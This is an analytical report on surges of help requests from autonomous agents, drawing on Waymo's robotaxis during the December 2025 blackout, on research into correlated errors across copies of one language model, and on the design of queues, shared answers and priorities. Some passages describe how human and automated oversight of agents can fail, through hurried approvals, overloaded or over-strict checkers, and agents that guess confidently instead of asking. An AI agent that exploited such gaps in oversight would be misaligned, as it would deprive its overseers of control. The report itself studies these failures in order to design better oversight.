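The share of requests that people approve is a poor measure of this problem. If 98 out of 100 requests are harmless, someone who approves every request without reading it will be right 98% of the time. A better test would mix a few harmful requests into the harmless ones, vary how quickly requests arrive, and compare how many harmful ones people catch at each speed. It should also record how long people spend on each request, to help show whether any drop at higher speeds comes from reading too quickly or from losing track of what each agent is doing.

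### Slower answers and worse answers

Waymo's agents can still give a driverless car good advice after it has waited half an hour, because they see live video and judge the scene as it is when they open the request. A delay after the agent has looked is more dangerous, because the scene may change before the advice arrives. The car's software checks for such changes before it acts.

Pressure to clear a queue could still make answers worse. In the invented power cut, 12 responders could end the overload without extra staff if they cut the time per answer from 60 seconds to 13.5. That would free hundreds of cars, and a manager under pressure to clear the streets might encourage it. But if hurrying raised the error rate from one answer in 1,000 to one in 100, the number of wrong answers would rise from less than one an hour to 32, partly because responders would be giving more than four times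 as many answers. The car's software would catch some of these mistakes but, as the school bus case showed, not all of them.

Confirmation checks are especially easy to answer carelessly. If the car's plan is nearly always right, an agent can approve it without looking closely and rarely see a bad result. A surge of similar questions might strengthen that habit, but agents who have just looked at 50 dark intersections could also become quicker at recognising a dangerous one. Measurements are needed to establish whether either effect occurs.

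There is no public evidence that Waymo's agents gave worse answers on 20 December 2025. Waymo has acknowledged slower answers, but neither its filing nor the city's gives an error rate. Waymo says over 96% of stoppages ended with the car driving on, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of the answers, because a car can also drive on after bad advice.

The closest thing to contrary evidence is anecdotal. The Taxi Workers Alliance quoted a news report in which witnesses and online commenters described Waymos driving through dark intersections without stopping and narrowly missing human drivers. None of these accounts shows that an agent had advised the car to cross. The software may have acted alone, since Waymo's cars crossed many dark signals without requesting help.

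Waymo could settle the question by having experts review a sample of the evening's answers and a sample from an ordinary Saturday, without telling them which was which. The share of advice that the cars' software rejected each hour would also help. A rise in rejections after 5 pm could mean agents were making more mistakes, although fast-changing traffic could produce the same pattern.

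## Can AI agents outside driving surge in the same way?

AI agents that write software, answer customers or process invoices also stop to ask people for help. They could overload their responders as Waymo's cars did if three conditions held: many agents became unsure at about the same time, their requests went to the same small group of people, and waiting for an answer caused harm. Each condition exists in some workplaces, but nobody has published request counts from an event where all three occurred.

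### Why copies of one model have the same doubts

A language model is a program that uses billions of fixed numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible next word is. If a company runs 2,000 agents on one model, they all use the same weights, so agents that receive the same text calculate practically the same probabilities. Suppose an invoice has a box that could mean the price with or without tax. If one agent gives each reading about a 50% chance, the others will too. Human clerks would differ more, because one of them might have seen the form in an earlier job.

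Low confidence also seems to make models less willing to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could decline any of 1,000 answerable questions, and a model's confidence helped determine whether it declined. Declining a test question isn't quite the same as asking a person for help, but an agent that asks when its confidence is low will tend to ask about the same inputs as its copies.

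Copies of the same model don't always behave identically, because the software usually picks each word partly at random and each agent has its own instructions and earlier work. If the model's confidence is far below the level at which it asks for help, nearly every copy will ask. If it is close to that level, only some will, depending on chance.

Agents in a fleet also spend most of their time on different tasks. The uncertainty they share has no effect until the same problem, such as a new form or an expired password, appears in all of those tasks.

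### Research on algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, by analogy with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* whether monoculture could do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both buy it, the firm that hires second takes the next name on that list, which may contain a mistake that an independent ranking might have corrected. They proved that, under two conditions on the rankings, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better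 by buying the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither bought it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is about the quality of decisions under ordinary conditions. A surge of help requests fits the older warning about shocks, which they describe but don't need for their proof.

Later studies measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

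Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore give an operator less variety.

Those pairs were different models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, also measured copies of the same model. They asked small models to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between the errors of two copies averaged 0.68, compared with 0.40 for two different models. They converted this into a number of independent forecasters:

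effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The denominator is the same factor by which correlation increased the variance of requests from a fleet of cars. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies hardly helps. In simulated betting markets, groups of 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than one copy alone. On most questions, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong.

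Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When it went from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54. In one family of models, training the models to favour the kinds of answers people prefer raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The exact figures may not apply to the models that companies use as agents. Those models are larger than any in the study, where the largest had 70 billion weights, and the study's questions about misconceptions may produce unusually similar errors.

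### Does using several models help?

Evidence suggests that running several companies' models gives an operator limited protection against them all failing together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that coding agents wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust. A correlation could be calculated for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests. Using different agents didn't remove the correlation either.

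*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. These correlations overstate how much the models have in common, because each error is the difference between a model's forecast and an outcome that is the same for all of them. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing from the same source.

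*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. If a test contains many questions that are hard for every model, even unrelated models will fail many of the same questions.

The objection matters less to the people who answer help requests. They receive just as many questions whether the agents are unsure because of their models' training or because a form is too unclear for any model. But the objection does affect the remedy, because replacing half of the agents with another company's model would help little if the form confuses every model.

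### Agents can be wrong together without asking anyone

These studies measured wrong answers, and an agent that gets an answer wrong asks for help only if it has some doubt about it. The agents in Begin and colleagues' markets typically stated a confidence of 0.9 to 1.0, although about three in ten of their answers were wrong. If 2,000 invoice agents misread a new box with that much confidence, they would pay the wrong amounts and send the help desk few requests.

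A second model can check the first and send disagreements to a person, but it won't catch errors that both models make. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, both accept 5%, which is no improvement on using the better model alone.

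*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined shared errors in 15 models from five families. In one test, a simple classifier used each model's internal activity to label claims true or false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

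Models also differ widely in how readily they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on the same seven office tasks, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, while Gemini never asked. GPT-5.2 may have asked nearly every time on about half of the tasks, in which case a confusing form would stop almost every copy. Or it may have asked about half of the time on every task, in which case the form would stop about half of the copies and the rest would guess.

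Timing could add to a surge. Across the models, 72% of first questions came between a quarter and halfway through a session. Agents that started similar tasks together, as they might in an overnight run, would therefore tend to ask around the same time.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) found similar differences among newer agents that operate a computer through its screen. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other agent did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% were about something the user had already stated.

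The wording of the task had a much larger effect. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the plan first and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. A company that added a request for review to all its agents' standing instructions might therefore see about five times as many requests that day, even with the same model and the same work.

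### How often do working agents stop?

The most detailed figures from real use are about Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic had Claude classify Claude Code's reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The right-hand column of this table adds examples of changes that could give many agents the same reason at once.

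| Reason for stopping | Share | A change that could affect many agents |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A new company rule that conflicts with the usual method |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A fault in a service that all the agents use |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A changed form or task template |
| To request missing passwords, keys or access | 12% | An expired key or a permission change |
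| To get approval before acting | 11% | A stricter approval policy |

Shared causes probably arise most easily from problems with access. If a company replaces a password that all its agents use, each agent will fail the next time it needs that password, however capable the model is. A more capable model might avoid an unnecessary question about a form, but it shouldn't work around a missing permission. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The data also come almost entirely from programming.

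Since those measurements, developers have greatly reduced the number of routine approvals. When OpenAI's Codex, another programming agent, needs to go beyond its normal permissions, it can now send the action to a second AI agent for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval and three did under automatic review.

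Anthropic made a similar system the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The remaining requests may take people longer to answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

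When an automatic checker handles routine requests, each person can supervise more agents but depends more on the checker. If the checker in OpenAI's snapshot failed and all of its work went to people, interruptions would rise 240-fold, from 3 to 720. A company that had cut its staff to match the lower number couldn't answer them all.

Claude Code avoids part of this problem because it doesn't pass all of the work to people. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, when the model that checks actions is overloaded, Claude Code holds back the actions that need checking and usually tries again. Meanwhile, it can still read files, search and make edits in its working folder. An overloaded checker could therefore delay many agents at once without producing many help requests.

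A checker that became too strict would be more likely to cause a surge. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. A faulty update to the checker could push many sessions past those limits within minutes, though the approval requests would normally go to each session's own user.

### Who receives the requests?

Users who answer only their own agents are hard to overload, because each new agent brings a person who can answer it. A bad update might interrupt a million users, but each would have one question to deal with. Those users might still overwhelm the developer's support staff if they all asked for help.

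One person who supervises 20 agents is more exposed to a surge, because a shared cause could stop all 20 while the supervisor can deal with only one at a time. A central desk that serves a whole organisation is closest to Waymo's arrangement. In customer service, an AI agent hands difficult conversations to a support team. A bank could send doubtful payments to a few fraud analysts, and a security department could have analysts decide whether an agent may disconnect a suspicious computer. A new type of payment card could make the bank's software unsure about thousands of legitimate payments, which would all go to the same analysts.

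*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations limit each reviewer's workload and track how long requests have been waiting. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

### 2,000 invoice agents and a desk of ten

Suppose a company has 2,000 agents that process invoices and ten people who answer the agents' questions. Each agent asks once every 20 working hours on average, and each answer takes three minutes. That makes 100 requests an hour, enough to keep five people busy, and by the Erlang C formula fewer than 4% of requests have to wait.

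At nine one morning, the company's invoice system switches to a new form. All 2,000 agents stop and ask whether the amount in a certain box includes tax. The desk can answer 200 questions an hour, so answering every agent separately takes ten hours. If the desk closes at five, 400 agents are still waiting.

Once agents get their answers, they go back to work and send their usual questions, which join the back of the queue. The desk takes nearly 14 working hours to catch up on both kinds of question. If everyone works from nine to five without a break, it catches up just before three the next afternoon.

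The delay depends heavily on who answers:

| Who answers | People | Agents per person | Time until the last agent has its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own user | 2,000 | 1 | 3 minutes |
| A supervisor for every 20 agents | 100 | 20 | 1 hour |
| A central desk | 10 | 200 | 10 hours |

In every case, people spend a total of 100 hours answering the question. The central desk takes longest because it divides that work among the fewest people. The times in the table apply only if everyone starts immediately. In practice, some users would be in meetings or asleep, and their agents would wait much longer than three minutes.

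Timing matters as much as the number of requests. If suppliers adopted the new form gradually, so that the 2,000 extra questions arrived evenly over a 40-hour week, the desk would receive 150 requests an hour. The staff would be busy 75% of the time, and the average wait would be about 20 seconds.

Some of the agents might also not ask. If only 52% of them did, as with GPT-5.2 in the office tasks, the desk could answer the 1,040 questions in a little over five hours. The other 960 would guess, and their mistakes might go unnoticed until a supplier complained.

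### When is waiting costly?

Most invoices are due weeks after they arrive, so a ten-hour delay would do the company little harm. A pause also does little harm when an agent is drafting a report or reorganising files, as long as nobody needs the result that day. A stopped car, by contrast, obstructs traffic immediately.

A payment run can have a firm deadline. If the company's bank accepts transfers only until 4 pm, the desk may answer 1,400 agents in time while the other 600 miss the deadline, and employees may not receive their wages on time. Waiting does almost no harm until the deadline passes, so the number of answers the desk can give before 4 pm is much more useful to the company than the average wait.

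Repairing a computer outage is closer to the situation on the road, because every minute of waiting prolongs the failure. Suppose 50 agents are restoring an online shop and each needs approval to restart a service. Two engineers who spend three minutes on each request need 75 minutes to answer them all. Agents can also block one another, much as cars do in a single lane. If the shop's payment service can't start until its database is running, approving the payment service's restart first doesn't shorten the outage.

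Anthropic's data suggest that most agent work is less urgent than driving, although they don't directly measure the harm caused by waiting. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in its sample of agents built by outside customers, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The second figure relates to the harm an action could do rather than its urgency, since restarting a service may be easy to reverse and still be very urgent.

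### Documented failures

There is no documented case of AI agents outside driving overwhelming their responders with help requests after a model update, a permission change or a cloud failure. The argument that they could do so rests mainly on the mechanism described above and on the comparison with driverless cars, though a few incidents show parts of the mechanism.

The closest match involves Fin, a customer service agent that the software company Intercom sells to other businesses. On 27 February 2026, Intercom announced that Fin was "escalating to support teams more than usual", according to Pingoru's *[US Hosting] Fin Performance Degradation* (2026), which reproduces the company's status notices. Intercom had a fix in place 22 minutes after the first notice. One shared fault did increase requests, but the notices don't show how many extra conversations there were or whether any support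 team fell behind.

In a more serious failure on 14 April, Fin first stopped replying, and its conversations went to the default inbox of each business's support team, according to notices copied by Pingoru (2026). After Fin resumed replying, it couldn't transfer customers who asked for a person from 12:20 to 13:00 UTC, Intercom (2026) reports. A team that judged demand only by the number of transfers would have seen demand appear to fall during those 40 minutes, even though customers still needed help, much as driverless cars that lose their connection send no requests.

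A week later, an update to Intercom's software exposed a hidden defect and Fin failed again. Intercom later promised changes that would let Fin resume interrupted conversations by itself, so that its customers' support teams would not have to recover them by hand. The update had therefore created work for people at many businesses at once, but the work came from interrupted conversations rather than from unsure agents asking for help.

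Several competing AI services failed on 3 September 2026. Claude was down for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two, according to *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (Backspace Technologies, 2026), a press release from a South African telecoms company. Grok also failed, and Gemini appeared to have problems too, according to *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026). Backspace Technologies lists a different cause for each of the three services it covers, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

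A business that kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude could have lost both that day. Agents that depended on these models couldn't have sent help requests while the models were down, so any extra demand on staff would have come from customers who phoned instead. Backspace Technologies asks who would have answered the phone but doesn't say how many people called.

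## Can one human answer serve a whole fleet?

The 2,000 invoice agents all asked the same question, and the desk spent 100 staff hours repeating one answer. One person could have checked the new form in three minutes. If software had then passed the answer to every agent, they could all have been back at work by 9:05. Many surges consist of one question asked many times, because a shared cause makes many systems unsure about the same thing.

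A shared answer can also go to systems that never requested help. The company could send it to agents that had guessed what the box meant and have them correct their invoices before the next payment run.

### The steps of a shared answer

An operator that wants to answer a whole fleet at once needs a procedure along these lines:

1. Software counts requests by type and alerts a manager when one type rises far above its usual rate.
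2. The software groups requests that seem to have the same cause, using details such as a form's version number or a car's location.
3. A person examines several requests from the group, along with outside evidence such as the electricity company's outage map, and decides whether one answer fits them all.
4. The operator sends the answer to every affected system, including those that haven't asked.
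5. The answer applies only to a stated area or type of document, and lapses at a stated time.
6. A person withdraws it early if it proves wrong or the condition ends.

Counting each type of request separately makes it easier to spot a surge early, when it is still too small to stand out in the total. Suppose the invented fleet of 800 cars sends 800 requests in an ordinary hour, 12 of them about dark signals. That averages about 67 requests every five minutes, including one about a dark signal. If seven more cars send requests about dark signals in one five-minute period, the total rises to 74, which is well within its normal variation, but the count for dark signals rises from one to eight. If requests were independent, chance alone would produce a count that high only about once a year.

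Requests about dark signals aren't fully independent even on an ordinary day, since one broken signal on a busy street could produce eight requests in five minutes. An operator could avoid many false alarms by counting how many different intersections the requests involve.

The alert also needs to count requests when cars send them, not when responders answer them. In the hypothetical power cut, the number of answers per hour hardly changed, so a manager watching only that figure would see nothing alarming while hundreds of cars stood still.

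Even a good alert based on help requests might come too late. In San Francisco, requests surged an hour or more after much of the city lost power. An operator could get an earlier warning by counting the dark traffic signals its cars detect, whether or not the cars ask for help with them.

### What Waymo changed after the blackout

Three days after the blackout, Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". It told the California Public Utilities Commission that it has kept the checks, but that by 30 January 2026 it had added the alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Marking a region gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests.

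Marking a region can reduce a car's uncertainty about what it detects, but unlike answering a question, it doesn't tell the car to cross a particular intersection. Waymo hasn't explained how the cars use the information, but a simple calculation shows why it could help.

Suppose a car's cameras detect no light on a traffic signal. Either the signal is off or the cameras have missed a light that is on. If one signal in 1,000 is off on an ordinary day, and the cameras miss a lit signal one time in 1,000, the two explanations are about equally likely, so it makes sense to ask a person. In a marked region where 95% of signals are off, the chance that this one is off exceeds 99.99%, and the car has little reason to ask.

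Confirming that a signal is off doesn't establish whether it is safe for the car to go. Waymo's descriptions of the checks fit either question. A spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive (2025) that cars had waited "to confirm the state of the affected intersections", while the January filing describes checks that it is "safe and appropriate" to proceed. If most of the December requests came from uncertainty about the signals, marking the region could prevent most of them, but it would help much less with requests that came from uncertainty about other drivers.

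A mark that outlasts the blackout could also cause mistakes. Once power returns, a car that still treats the region as dark would treat any lit signal its cameras miss as a dead one. At the invented rate of one miss in 1,000, that would happen about seven times in 7,000 crossings, sometimes at a red light. Waymo hasn't published who sets the mark, what evidence that person needs, how closely the marked area follows the edge of an outage, or when the mark lapses.

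The mark also has to reach the cars, even if the blackout has disrupted mobile networks, as the December one did. A short message needs much less capacity than live video, so it might get through when a request for help would not. Waymo could also send it before many cars have requested help.

No public report appears to describe a later blackout that tested either change. San Francisco's two large disruptions of 2026, the traffic jam after the July fireworks and the November flood, had other causes. Smaller power cuts have probably darkened signals on Waymo's routes since January, but the company has published no results from them. The most useful data would be the number of requests per 100 dark signals crossed, inside and outside marked regions, and any collisions or near misses at those signals. Without the safety data, a fall in requests could mean either that the cars were assessing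 intersections more accurately or that they were no longer requesting help when they should.

### One mistake repeated hundreds of times

The main objection to sharing a responder's answer across a fleet is that, if the answer is wrong, hundreds of cars could make the same mistake within minutes, instead of just one.

Sharing an answer doesn't necessarily increase the average number of mistakes. Suppose the people at the invoice desk are wrong 1% of the time. If they answer 2,000 agents separately and their errors are independent, they will give 20 wrong answers on average, and usually between 11 and 29. If they send one answer to all 2,000 agents, the average is still 20, but there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of 2,000.

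For invoices, one shared mistake might be easier to fix than twenty scattered ones. The first supplier to complain would expose it, and the company could find every invoice that had relied on the answer, while scattered mistakes might go unnoticed. On the road, a company can't undo a collision, and hundreds of cars that ignored the same hazard could endanger people across a district before anyone withdrew the instruction.

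The calculation also overstates how much protection separate answers give, because people with the same training may all misread the same confusing form in the same way.

Remote agents sometimes give dangerous answers. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the school bus case mentioned earlier, which took place in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out while it picked up children. The car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

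No crash occurred. It was a clear morning, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Investigators haven't yet determined the probable cause, and the preliminary account doesn't mention a surge of requests or a shortage of agents.

That wrong answer affected one Waymo. A system that sent it to every car with a question about a school bus could have put children at risk across the city. An operator shouldn't group such questions, because each answer depends on a particular bus and can change within seconds. The meaning of a box on an invoice, by contrast, stays the same until someone changes the form.

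A flaw in the software that Waymo's cars share had already caused a similar mistake in many places. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo had designed all its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and this sensible aim seems to have contributed to the illegal manoeuvre.

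Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the agency opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. An operator that corrects a shared mistake therefore has to check that the correction works.

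### When similar requests need different answers

Requests can look alike and still need different answers. At a dark traffic signal, a driver should normally stop and then take turns, as at a four-way stop. But if a police officer is directing traffic, the driver must follow the officer's signals, even when it would otherwise be the driver's turn. Two cars a block apart could both send requests about a dark signal when one should take its turn and the other should stay put because an officer is holding its lane.

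On 20 December, police were directing traffic at some of San Francisco's dark traffic lights but not at others. An instruction to treat every dark light as a four-way stop would have been wrong at the intersections with police, unless each car recognised the officer and followed the officer's hand signals.

In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall because its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for hand signals. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but then briefly lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

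A crash in Austin in May 2026 shows how taking turns can go wrong when police are directing traffic. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account. A Waymo stopped at the intersection, then moved forward once the cross traffic had cleared. An officer had directed another car to enter, and the two cars collided as the Waymo slowed to yield. Both were towed, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo's account doesn't mention a dark signal or a remote agent, and it is unclear whether this collision led to the recall.

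In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if someone other than a police officer waves it through a red light. In a blackout, a passer-by might step into an intersection to help. A person looking at that intersection can judge whether to trust the passer-by's signals, but someone writing one instruction for the whole city can't.

Operators could use their own records to learn which requests are safe to group. For each type of request, they could compare the answers that responders gave to different cars in the same area within about half an hour. If 999 answers in 1,000 were the same, a shared answer would probably be reasonable, and the exception might reveal a detail the grouping should account for. If only nine in ten were the same, a shared answer would be wrong for about one car in ten. Waymo could make this comparison for the confirmation checks of 20 December.

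### Testing an answer before everyone gets it

An operator can try an answer on a few systems before sending it to the rest. A trial works well for catching an answer that is wrong for every system. If the desk has said the new box on the invoice includes tax when it excludes it, checking five completed invoices against the suppliers' own figures should reveal the mistake.

Rare exceptions are harder to find this way. Suppose an instruction to cross dark signals is wrong at one intersection in 100. Twenty trial crossings at randomly chosen intersections would have an 82% chance of missing every such intersection. It would take about 300 crossings to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A trial on a few cars is therefore weak evidence that an instruction is safe throughout a city.

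A second reviewer can catch some mistakes before a trial begins. If two people each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 questions. They will disagree about 2% of the time, and a third person can then decide. This extra work is manageable because one answer replaces hundreds.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers rely on the same unclear camera view, or if the second knows what the first decided. It is better for them to answer separately and use different cars' cameras. A copy of the agents' own AI model would make a poor second reviewer, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

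How much an answer needs to be checked should depend on what it allows. An operator can often send a restriction quickly, because an unnecessary one mainly loses business. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water, Waymo tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. All the affected cars had the interim update by 20 April 2026. In November, Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways after some cars entered closed lanes.

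Letting cars cross without asking requires stronger evidence, because a mistake could injure someone. But restrictions can also be dangerous. Ordering every car to stop immediately could block streets that emergency crews need.

### Exceptions and expiry

A shared answer can leave the unusual cases to people. When traffic signals are dark, an operator could tell cars to take turns but still ask for help if they detect a person directing traffic, an emergency vehicle or a blocked crossing. In the hypothetical power cut, if one request in ten met those conditions, responders would receive 320 requests an hour instead of 3,200, which the 12 responders could handle easily.

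This depends on whether the cars can recognise exceptions, and Waymo's software had trouble with one kind, hand signals. The operator can add some protection by sharing exceptions as well as answers. If one car or remote agent detects an officer at an intersection, the system can withdraw the general instruction there for every other car.

Each answer should also include an expiry time, so that a car that loses its connection and misses a withdrawal message still stops using the answer.

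Choosing that time involves a trade-off between the responders' workload and the risk of outdated answers. Suppose the invented power cut affects 200 intersections, and the 3,200 requests an hour are spread evenly among them. Each intersection then produces 16 requests an hour, or one every 3.75 minutes. A responder examines one intersection, and every car that arrives there uses the answer until it expires. The next car then has to ask again. The number of answers that responders must give is

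answers per hour = 200 / (L + 1/16)

where *L* is the time in hours for which an answer lasts. Suppose also that officers begin directing traffic at 20 of the intersections each hour, that each one stays for the rest of the outage, and that the cars fail to notice them. A shared answer is then out of date from the moment an officer arrives until it expires. The table assumes that each answer takes a responder 60 seconds.

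| How long an answer lasts | Answers needed per hour | Responders kept busy | Crossings per hour based on an outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car only | 3,200 | 53 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 1,371 | 23 | 8 |
| 15 minutes | 640 | 11 | 32 |
| 30 minutes | 356 | 6 | 71 |
| 1 hour | 188 | 3 | 151 |

The 12 responders can keep up if answers last at least 13 minutes. If answers lasted 30 minutes, the responders would have plenty of spare time, but about 71 crossings an hour would rely on answers that had become wrong. A single mark covering the whole region would take even less of the responders' time, but without other safeguards it would not reflect any local change until someone withdrew it.

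Withdrawing an answer as soon as any car detects an officer improves the trade-off considerably. If each car independently has a 90% chance of noticing the officer, and the first car to notice cancels the answer for the others, the number of crossings falls from 71 to about two. The improvement would be much smaller if a parked lorry hid the officer from every approaching car, or if all the cars' software failed to recognise the same gesture.

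## Who should be helped first, and what should the others do while they wait?

A shared answer handles requests that are alike. The exceptions still need individual attention, and a large surge may contain hundreds of them. Responders have to decide which of these to take first, and every car or agent has to do something while it waits.

### Ranking requests by the cost of delay

A rule from queueing theory gives each request a score:

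priority = cost of one minute's delay / minutes needed to answer

Responders always take the request with the highest score next. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule. *A Simple Policy for Multiple Queues with Size-Independent Service Times* (2013) explains that *c* is the cost of waiting and *μ* is the inverse of the average answering time.

Suppose one car has stopped in a lane with five vehicles stuck behind it, and another car is parked at the kerb. The car in the lane delays six vehicles and needs a two-minute answer, so its priority is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The parked car delays only itself and needs a 30-second answer, so its priority is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The car in the lane should therefore be helped first. This makes the parked car wait two more minutes, a loss of two vehicle-minutes, while the opposite order would hold six vehicles for another half minute, a loss of three. If the car in the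 lane needed a four-minute answer, its priority would be 1.5 and the parked car should be helped first.

The rule also works for a longer queue because, by the same comparison, swapping any two neighbouring requests that are in the wrong order lowers the total cost. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) confirms that the rule gives the lowest expected cost when one server clears a fixed backlog. An operator doesn't need to know the answering times in advance. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) found that in many settings, using the average times observed so far adds only a limited total cost, however long the system runs.

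First come, first served ignores how much harm a delay causes and how long each request takes to answer. Suppose power has just returned to the invented city, and 600 cars are waiting for 12 responders who need 60 seconds per answer. Sixty of the cars each hold up five human drivers, while the other 540 have reached the kerb and block nobody. The two groups are evenly mixed in the queue, and no new requests arrive. Clearing the queue takes 50 minutes whether the responders answer in order of arrival or help the blocking cars first.

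| Order | Average wait, 60 blocking cars | Average wait, 540 parked cars | Total delay in vehicle-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 25.5 minutes | 25.5 minutes | 22,950 |
| Blocking cars first | 3 minutes | 28 minutes | 16,200 |

The parked cars wait two and a half minutes longer, and 360 vehicles get moving more than 20 minutes sooner.

A few requests can matter far more than the rest. A car in front of an ambulance should go to the head of the queue, but its cameras may not show that an ambulance is coming. The operator may learn this only when an emergency dispatcher calls its hotline. The operator therefore needs to connect the hotline to the queue of requests, so that a call can raise a particular car's priority.

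### When a separate score for each request is not enough

The cμ rule assumes that helping one car has no effect on the others. In a line of stopped cars, the front car's score should include the delay to the whole line, and the cars behind it should score zero until it moves. The scores then depend on every car's position, and software has to recalculate them after each answer.

Low-scoring requests may also never get an answer while a surge continues. An operator can prevent this by increasing the penalty for each further minute a request waits, which leads to the generalised cμ rule. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) notes that this rule is close to optimal when a system is working near its capacity. It can do badly at other times, particularly when jobs have deadlines. If a payment must leave by 4 pm and waiting carries no penalty until then, the rule treats the payment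 as urgent only after it is late. In simulations, giving such jobs priority before their deadlines substantially reduced the total penalty.

Some AI agents also find the answer themselves while they wait for help. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied agents that share one person's help and can search their own records in the meantime. They proved that scoring each task on its own does not always identify the right question to answer next, whatever score is used.

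Their example has three tasks. Task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Task B is less urgent, and a search has a 10% chance of answering it. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for B first. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer it. When C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for an expected cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for A first. A search will probably answer A in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C.

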